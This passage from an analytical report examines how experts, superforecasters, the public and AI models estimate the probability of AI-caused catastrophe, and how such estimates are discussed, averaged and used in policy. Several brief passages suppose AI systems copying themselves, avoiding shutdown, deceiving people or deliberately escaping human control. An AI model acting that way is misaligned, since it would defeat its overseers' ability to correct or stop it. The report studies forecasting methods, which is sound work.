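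They add that small errors in a probability can become large errors in the estimated size of a loss. Suppose someone is asked for the death toll that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, and her sense of the probability is wrong by a factor of ten. Her answer will be wrong by a factor of about three in the first world and 100 in the second. Asking for quantiles instead of probabilities therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

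Tetlock and colleagues had replied to the original criticism that the programme was never meant to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and colleagues also argued that a government has to decide which warnings to act on, and that if it didn't judge how likely the threats were, anyone with a frightening story could block a new technology, as critics tried to do with genetically modified crops. In an illustrative calculation, a government that wanted to catch 84% of real threats would raise a false alarm in 50% of the cases where there was no threat using superforecasters, and in 67% using ordinary forecasters.

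But Tetlock and colleagues conceded that the benefits of superforecasting methods probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. So neither side claims that success in the tournaments proves skill at estimating a 1-in-10,000 risk.

Taleb's objection is strongest when the threshold is low. For an event that kills at least 50 people, the probability gives very little information about the expected loss. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the toll can be at most ten times the threshold. For human extinction, no larger loss of life is possible, so the second part of the formula is zero and the probability alone gives the expected deaths.

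A study can therefore answer much of the objection by asking for the probability of at least a million deaths, 10 million, 100 million and 800 million, since the expected loss depends on these probabilities. All three groups can answer such questions, and software can flag when someone gives a larger death toll a higher probability than a smaller one. No one yet knows whether any group can estimate the smallest of these probabilities to within a factor of ten.

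## Group discussion and combining the answers

After respondents first answer, a designer must decide whether to let them talk and answer again, and how to combine the answers into one figure. Discussion made forecasts of ordinary political events more accurate, but it changed few minds when experts and superforecasters argued about catastrophes. When answers range from 10% to one in a million, the type of average used can change the result more than which group is asked.

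### What teams did for accuracy

The best evidence on discussion comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned volunteers to different working arrangements. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compares the three used in the first year. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and the rest joined teams of up to 25 who shared news and arguments on a website. The project dropped the middle arrangement in the second year. The table gives Brier scores on the older 0-to-2 scale for people without probability training.

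| Arrangement | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Teams were more accurate than people working alone in both years. In the first year, most of their lead appeared after the first week, perhaps because members passed on news as it came in. In the second year, the teams were well ahead from the start. The advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early and how often people forecast. The teams had received extra training in how to criticise each other constructively, so the experiment measured the effect of discussion and that training together.

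In the second year, the 60 superforecasters worked in five teams of 12 and scored far better than the ordinary teams. But none of them worked alone, so we can't tell how much discussion helped them.

Discussion can also make a group overconfident. In 2011, forecasters estimated the probability that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. One case is weak evidence, but almost every catastrophe would be a surprise of this kind.

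### Why months of debate changed few minds

FRI's 2022 tournament was a harder test of discussion. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The gap halved in percentage points, but as a ratio it fell only from 12 to 8. The superforecasters also lowered their estimates slightly, moving away from the experts' view, so the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called persuasion "largely a wash". He noted that the experts' change was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and that news during the tournament might have caused it.

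Karger described one exchange in which an expert based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. The two made little progress. However, people sometimes changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a specific fact they had missed.

Several participants blamed the format in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said that after months of work, people had run out of energy by the time the two groups met, and that nothing then required them to post. Another had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. This participant had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, and suggested that teams of three to five might have been more engaging. A third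 doubted that anyone changes their mind in a slow comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. The first participant thought other causes mattered more than the loss of energy, and wondered whether loyalty to their own team had made both sides stubborn.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complaining that the organisers spread the efforts at persuasion over 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. The main success he remembered was with a colleague who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to research on the problem. But he couldn't get most sceptics to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

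Better conditions might not have been enough. FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their earlier views. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants mainly looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, since nobody could prove them wrong about the distant future for a long time. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

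The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, but this could happen if everyone assumed that others thought as they did. Most participants gave low probabilities of extinction, so someone who put it at 1% and assumed others agreed would have been nearly right, while someone who put it at 30% and assumed the same would have been far off.

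### The adversarial collaboration on AI

The year after the tournament, FRI tried again with fewer people and a single subject. This project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks on the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that it would last at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were concerned about it, and all of them were domain experts. Participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

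| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The collaboration fixed many of the problems that participants in the tournament had complained about, but the two sides' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap. The estimates moved only slightly, and some of that movement had causes other than the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

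The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions on common topics of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, would narrow it even less.

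Both sides expected AI to become very powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Such outcomes included a halving of the population and widespread misery as well as existential catastrophe.

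Their starting assumptions differed too. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants expected people to fare badly beside something more intelligent, just as many large animals died out after humans arrived. A few more weeks of debate seem unlikely to change these assumptions.

FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the participants who were concerned about AI. Their medians therefore don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The project is more useful as a guide to what discussion can do. It didn't produce a shared estimate, but it showed that the groups disagreed more about timing than about whether AI could eventually do great harm. A survey designer could learn this without eight weeks of debate by asking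 about several dates and several kinds of harm.

### Whether the public should discuss the question

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether discussion makes an ordinary survey sample's estimates of rare catastrophes more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers are the closest comparison, but they were highly educated and had chosen to spend months on forecasting. Most survey respondents would be talking with strangers about a subject they had hardly considered.

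Mellers and colleagues list several ways groups go wrong. Members tend to talk about what everybody already knows instead of what only one person knows. Some leave the work to others or copy earlier answers. These problems could be worse among people with little information to share, because whoever sounds most confident may decide the group's answer.

Showing respondents how other people answered takes much less effort than discussion, and it improved accuracy in the project's first year. On questions about extinction, however, it might only spread an error. Respondents who saw a median from FRI's public survey might take it for the crowd's considered opinion, when it mostly reflected the answer scale.

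A designer who wants to try discussion with the public should have a random part of the sample discuss the questions in groups of about five, and should include some questions with known answers. Everyone should answer privately before and after the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol. The same procedure works for experts and superforecasters, although they will probably need fewer questions and more time on each.

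Discussion also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, because teammates come to share each other's mistakes. Suppose 60 superforecasters work in five teams of 12, and the correlation between the errors of any two teammates is 0.2. Their average is as precise as that of about 19 people who never spoke to each other (60 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) ≈ 19). Researchers who ignore this will report a margin of error that is far too narrow.

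### Three kinds of average

Suppose five people give a catastrophe probabilities of 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.0001% and 0. The mean is 3.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 1%. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. A single zero makes the product zero, so researchers usually leave zeros out. The other four answers have a geometric mean of about 0.27%, a twelfth of the mean of all five.

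The next table shows what happens to each average when one answer changes.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five (zero left out of the geometric mean) | 3.2% | 1% | 0.27% |
| 10% becomes 50% | 11.2% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 0.0001% becomes 1 in 10 billion | 3.2% | 1% | 0.027% |
| Zero left out of all three averages | 4.0% | 3% | 0.27% |
| Zero counted as 1 in 100 million | 3.2% | 1% | 0.022% |

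The mean depends mostly on the most worried person and the geometric mean on the least worried. If a decision-maker thinks exactly one of the five people is right but has no idea which, she should use the mean as her probability of the catastrophe, because each answer has a one-in-five chance of being right. If she thinks all five answers are honest attempts at the same figure, and that people are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median is a good default because one extreme or careless answer can't move it far. However, it ignores how extreme the other answers are, which may matter if the most worried person knows something the others don't.

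The tournament's answers varied even more than these. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) analysed 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100, which he converted to a risk per year. Among the nonzero forecasts, the middle 90% ranged from the equivalent of about 1 in a million to about 37% by 2100.

| Average of the non-zero answers | Risk of AI-caused extinction per year | Total by 2100 at that constant rate |
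|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The mean is 22 times the geometric mean, so a newspaper could report a risk of nearly 9% or of less than half a percent from the same answers, depending on which average it used. By comparison, the AI experts' median at the end of the tournament was only eight times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap between the two averages comes from mixing the two groups, but people within each group also disagreed by many orders of magnitude.

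The choice of average also affects which risks look most important. By Grilo's figures, the average for AI-caused extinction is 73% of the average for extinction from any cause using means, 45% using medians and 40% using geometric means. Any of these figures could mislead a funder deciding how much of a budget to spend on AI if she didn't know which kind of average the researchers had used.

### Answers of exactly zero

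Seven of the 163 answers about AI were zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. All five zeros for extinction from any cause also came from superforecasters. Grilo excluded these answers because nobody can be certain that humanity will survive until 2100. He supposed that the forecasters meant an extremely small number.

Excluding answers of zero removes the least worried people, nearly all of them superforecasters. This raises the superforecasters' average and makes them look closer to the experts than they were. The median avoids this problem because a zero can stay in the ranking as the lowest answer, whatever the respondent meant by it.

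To calculate a geometric mean, the researcher has to replace each zero with a small number. In the five-person example, counting the zero as 1 in 100 million lowers the geometric mean to a twelfth of its previous value. In the tournament, the same replacement would lower it by about 43%, because the zeros were a small share of the answers. Counting them as 1 in 100 billion would lower it by about 57%. With a large panel, the exact number that replaces the zeros matters less than the choice between a mean and a geometric mean.

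Studies of ordinary events often replace zeros with much larger numbers. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, counted every zero as 1% and found that the exact figure made little difference to their results. On a question about extinction, this would put a superforecaster who typed zero above the superforecaster median of 0.38%. It is better to deal with the problem while people are still answering, when software can ask anyone who enters zero whether they mean less than 1 in a million, less than 1 in a billion or truly impossible.

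### Extremising

The average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious. Suppose ten people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%. Someone who had all ten pieces would be much more confident than 70%, but the average is still 70%. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. One common method uses odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

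new odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change, and larger values move it closer to 0% or 100%. With a = 2, odds of 70 to 30 become 4,900 to 900, which is a probability of about 84%.

Satopää and colleagues estimated how much to correct forecasts from people with different levels of expertise, using more than 2,300 Good Judgment Project volunteers' forecasts on 166 political questions. The volunteers rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The pooled forecasts were too close to 50% at all five levels, but less so at higher levels. People who know little about a question sensibly stay near 50%, which moves the average toward 50% too. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and where lower is better, a running average of the forecasts scored 0.111, while a model that corrected for each level's caution scored 0.096.

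This is one of the few places with direct evidence for treating groups differently, at least on ordinary questions. It suggests a pool of laypeople needs more extremising than a pool of specialists. Superforecasters who have already shared their evidence in a team may need less than those who worked alone, because each forecast already includes what the others know. But the five levels were self-ratings by educated volunteers, so the study doesn't establish the right value of a for experts, superforecasters or the public.

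Extremising is risky for rare events because even a modest correction has a very large effect. The table applies such a correction to the end-of-tournament medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100.

| | Original | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.54% | 0.096% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.024% | 0.0015% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 8 | 23 | 66 |

With a = 2, the experts' estimate falls by a factor of about 30 and the superforecasters' by about 260, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can't learn the right value of a from past catastrophes because there have been too few. Satopää and colleagues recoded their questions so that half of the events counted as having happened. That rate is sensible for ordinary politics but far from a 1-in-10,000 risk.

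Extremising can move an estimate in the wrong direction. It assumes that people with no information would say 50%, but for an unheard-of disaster they might say 1 in 10,000. Suppose three specialists start from that figure, and each finds a separate warning sign that makes the disaster ten times as likely. Each will say about 0.1%. Someone who had seen all three signs would multiply the original odds by 1,000 and say about 9%, but extremising with a = 2 would turn the specialists' 0.1% into about 1 in a million. Until someone tests extremising on events with small, known probabilities, researchers shouldn't apply it to estimates of catastrophes from any group.

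### Pooling the groups or reporting them separately

If researchers put everyone's answers into one pool, the largest group will largely determine the result. On the LEAP panel, the public makes up 78% of the respondents and superforecasters 3%, so a pooled median would mostly show what the public thinks. Giving each group equal weight avoids this, but it assumes that the groups are equally reliable. Researchers would still have to choose which average to use. For example, the experts' forecast of 3% and the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% have an arithmetic mean of 1.7% and a geometric mean of 1.1%.

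Karger objects to combining the groups' forecasts. In his interview with Rodriguez, he said that a weighted average implies that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups, when both could be too high or too low. He suggested that anyone using the forecasts should run the analysis with each group's figure and see whether the conclusion changes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives very different results depending on which group's forecasts it uses.

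Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk of extinction from AI is above 0.1%. The experts' and superforecasters' medians are both above that threshold, so the government can go ahead without knowing which group is right. If the threshold is 1% instead, only the experts' median is above it. A pooled figure of 1.7% or 1.1% would seem to justify the measure, but only because of an arbitrary choice of weights.

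For rare catastrophes, researchers should therefore normally report each group's answers separately, using the same kind of average for every group. They should also publish the individual answers, including the zeros, so that readers can calculate other averages. If a decision-maker insists on one number, the researchers can give a pooled estimate beside the group medians and state the weights. They should leave the public's answers out of the pooled estimate unless the purpose is to measure public opinion.

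## Asking the three groups about AI risk

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from 1 in 30 million to more than 1 in 5. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because researchers asked different people about different events and time periods, using different answer scales.

### Published estimates by group

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice asked for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning that at least 10% of the people alive die within five years. Rose Hadshar and FRI published the medians of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) summarise the newer figures, from the LEAP survey of May and June 2026. A dash means these summaries give no median for the group.

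| Median probability | Domain experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | – |
| 2022: AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | – |
| 2022: AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | – |
| 2022: extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| 2026: AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2026: AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | – | – |
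| 2026: AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | – | – |
| 2026: AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public's 2% estimate for extinction comes from the separate survey, in which people answered in percentages. The same sample gave 1 in 30 million on the "1 in X" scale.

Experts in 2026 gave less than half the probability of catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 that experts gave in 2022, although AI had improved faster than most forecasters expected. The drop may reflect differences between the two panels rather than a change in opinion. The 2022 tournament's experts were a small group with strong ties to effective altruism, and they gave their final answers after months of debate. LEAP's 2026 panel is much larger and more varied, and its members typically spend 44 minutes on a whole survey. Researchers would have to ask the 2022 experts again to find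 out whether opinions have changed.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed in 2022 even when they made the same assumption about technology. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without the assumption, the same respondents had given 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six.

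The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The five AI experts who did this best put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the AI experts. Superforecasters were better at this than experts, but that may not be a reason to trust their forecasts more. Hadshar and the institute found that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their colleagues thought.

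In 2026 LEAP also asked about catastrophe under particular assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. The figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. The median expert also attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress was slow and 67% if it was rapid. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be can therefore give very different overall probabilities if they expect different systems.

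The same explanation may account for the public's low estimate of the smaller disaster, since people who doubt that AI will soon run power grids will also doubt that it will soon damage one. In the previous LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents predicted when AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public also expected AI to have less effect on society by 2040. Yet only 42% of the public thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public's 35% estimate therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI is benign.

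Experts and superforecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Many superforecasters apparently expect both a serious AI disaster and a good overall result, so a high probability on this question doesn't measure general pessimism.

### Why one expert panel gave much higher figures

Another group of experts gave far higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and the use of AI in weapons. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible,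 minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no new measures. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. That is about 70 times the 0.3% that the LEAP experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

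Different definitions of a catastrophe could explain most of this gap. LEAP's catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. The Delphi study's definition required only a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or equally serious harm to something intangible, such as democracy. LEAP's question about the smaller disaster helps show how much the definition matters, because it has the same financial threshold as the Delphi study. The median expert gave that disaster a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, which is close to the Delphi figures and 50 times the same panel's estimate for a catastrophe by 2030.

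The comparison is rough. LEAP's smaller disaster needs only 50 deaths, which makes it more likely, but it has to be a single event, whereas the Delphi experts may have added up losses over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, or about $105 billion over five years at that rate. Only part of that involves AI, but an expert on fraud could still reach the "catastrophic" level by adding up losses that most people wouldn't call a catastrophe.

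Both questions also combine deaths with money, at very different rates. LEAP's question equates $100 billion with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. The Delphi scale equates the same sum with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. So LEAP's threshold is probably easiest to reach through an accident that kills a few dozen people, and the Delphi threshold through a financial loss. Anyone comparing groups should ask about deaths and money separately, because one group may think mainly of the deaths and another of the money.

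The choice of experts probably raised the Delphi figures too. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Most of the others nominated themselves or came through professional networks, and people who are worried about AI have more reason to volunteer. The experts also rated only the risks they considered within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Someone who has chosen to study AI-assisted weapons for years is likely to be more worried about them than a privacy specialist is.

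*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a more extreme example of how volunteers can differ from other respondents. It surveyed people at Harvard who had come to hear Soares argue that AI could wipe out humanity. Before the talk, their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% when AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023. Not all of the difference comes from who was surveyed, because Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose a range instead of entering a number.

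The five levels of harm could also have pushed the answers up, because people's answers drift towards equal shares, here 20% for each level. In the simple model used earlier, with a weight of 5% on the equal share, an expert who believed 0.3% would say 1.3%. For her to say 10%, the weight would have to be nearly 50%. This drift could therefore multiply a very small estimate several times, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. It can't raise any answer above 20%, and the averages for the two most dangerous risks were slightly higher than that.

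The researchers also combined the answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes, and means and medians differ most when experts disagree in this way. The individual answers are public, so anyone can calculate the medians and see how much of the gap remains.

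Measuring the other effects would require an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign the experts on one panel to four versions of the question. Half would be asked about a million deaths and half about 800 million. Within each half, some would give a single probability and others would spread 100 points over five levels. Each expert would also rate one randomly chosen risk outside her speciality. This would show which choices matter most, and a few hundred experts would be enough to detect differences as large as those in the published figures.

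The Delphi probabilities shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation for a similar reason. The study also can't show whether the experts were more worried than superforecasters or the public would have been, since neither group took part.

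### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Saeri and colleagues point out that under many risk management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable and would probably require action. They also say that their figures summarise what experts believe and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. If a government acted whenever an estimate passed 10%, its decisions would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the scale.

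The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI. They first published the argument in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 because talk of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, was influencing policy more than ever.

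One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

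Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for an asteroid impact, using past observations, because asteroids obey well-understood physical laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake such a guess for a measurement because it is given as a number.

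Their argument is partly about political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. If it banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, those who lost money would be entitled to ask where the probability behind the ban came from, and saying that it came from skilled forecasters would be a weak justification.

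Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, and both accept that companies may find forecasts of extinction useful in private decisions. Their objection applies fully to the tournament's question about extinction and probably to most of LEAP's question about catastrophe. It is much weaker against a question about an AI event that kills 50 people, because industrial accidents and cyberattacks provide some relevant history.

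One reply also relies on smaller disasters. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts headline probabilities but notes that people can observe smaller losses of money and life, which may tell us something about larger risks. If forecasters are consistently right about AI disasters that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, we have some reason to listen to them about one that could kill a million. But the largest disasters may have different causes. An AI system might deliberately escape human control without a series of steadily growing accidents beforehand.

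Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants a similar exercise for the worst AI risks. A government could use it to estimate how much damage a particular disaster could do, but not how likely that disaster is, so the exercise only partly answers the objection.

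Other writers want analysts to study how a catastrophe would come about. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, calls for carefully examining the actual routes to disaster and the assumptions behind any precise figure. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already map the steps from a fault to an accident and estimate the likelihood of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out what this kind of modelling would require for AI. Such a model would at least let critics see which estimate they dispute. Many of the estimates would still come from someone's judgement, though, so Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat their objection at each step.

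A different reply is that a rough probability is often good enough. In a comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, one reader argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, an effort to make the risk far smaller. The 2022 tournament gives this some support. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at an eighth of the experts' figure, yet when participants divided an extra $10,000 between ways of reducing existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. But the reply only works if the true probability lies in that range, and someone who thinks it is one in a million won't accept the same policy.

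Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some forecasters give low probabilities because they expect governments to step in, so a politician who cited those estimates as a reason to do nothing would remove one of the reasons they were low. In LEAP's survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some respondents also expected early disasters to prompt protective laws.

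The Delphi study avoided this problem by asking each question twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. For dangerous capabilities, the experts' average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12%. That difference is more useful to a government than either number, although the experts may have had different safeguards in mind.

These replies don't show that anyone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that. No group has a track record of forecasting such events, and the question format alone can change the public's answers enormously. But a government that ignores the probabilities still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and that decision also depends on someone's judgement. It is safer to look for policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, and to publish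 the reasons behind those estimates, than to act on one group's figure.

### AI systems as another kind of respondent

Researchers can now ask AI systems the same questions they ask people. Karger and colleagues built a set of questions called ForecastBench to compare the two. By July 2026, several AI systems had matched superforecasters on it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models.

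The superforecasters had answered in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, criticised this comparison. The company added that these superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. It has a commercial interest in the matter, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments show that teams are more accurate.

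Good Judgment also suspected the systems of copying market prices. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, and an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had given forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with market prices. As of 11 August 2026, none clearly beat the price after an adjustment for the number of forecasters tested, though the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came close. So the test doesn't establish that either could do as well on a question without a market price.

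Results elsewhere support the claim of parity on ordinary questions. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth in the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with one of the companies that make such systems.

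AI systems are therefore about as good as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, so their estimates of catastrophe raise the same doubts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists open questions, including whether the systems can forecast decades ahead or judge what would happen under a particular policy. They are known to be weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September.

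FRI already publishes AI systems' estimates of the risk of catastrophe on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. At its launch in September 2026, it used four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The table gives the models' medians beside those of the LEAP experts, who answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Four AI models | LEAP experts |
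|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' answers for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median came from only four models, made by two companies, so replacing one could change it noticeably. In October, Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050. The dashboard updates every week, so the fall from 6% could reflect news, a change of models or chance.

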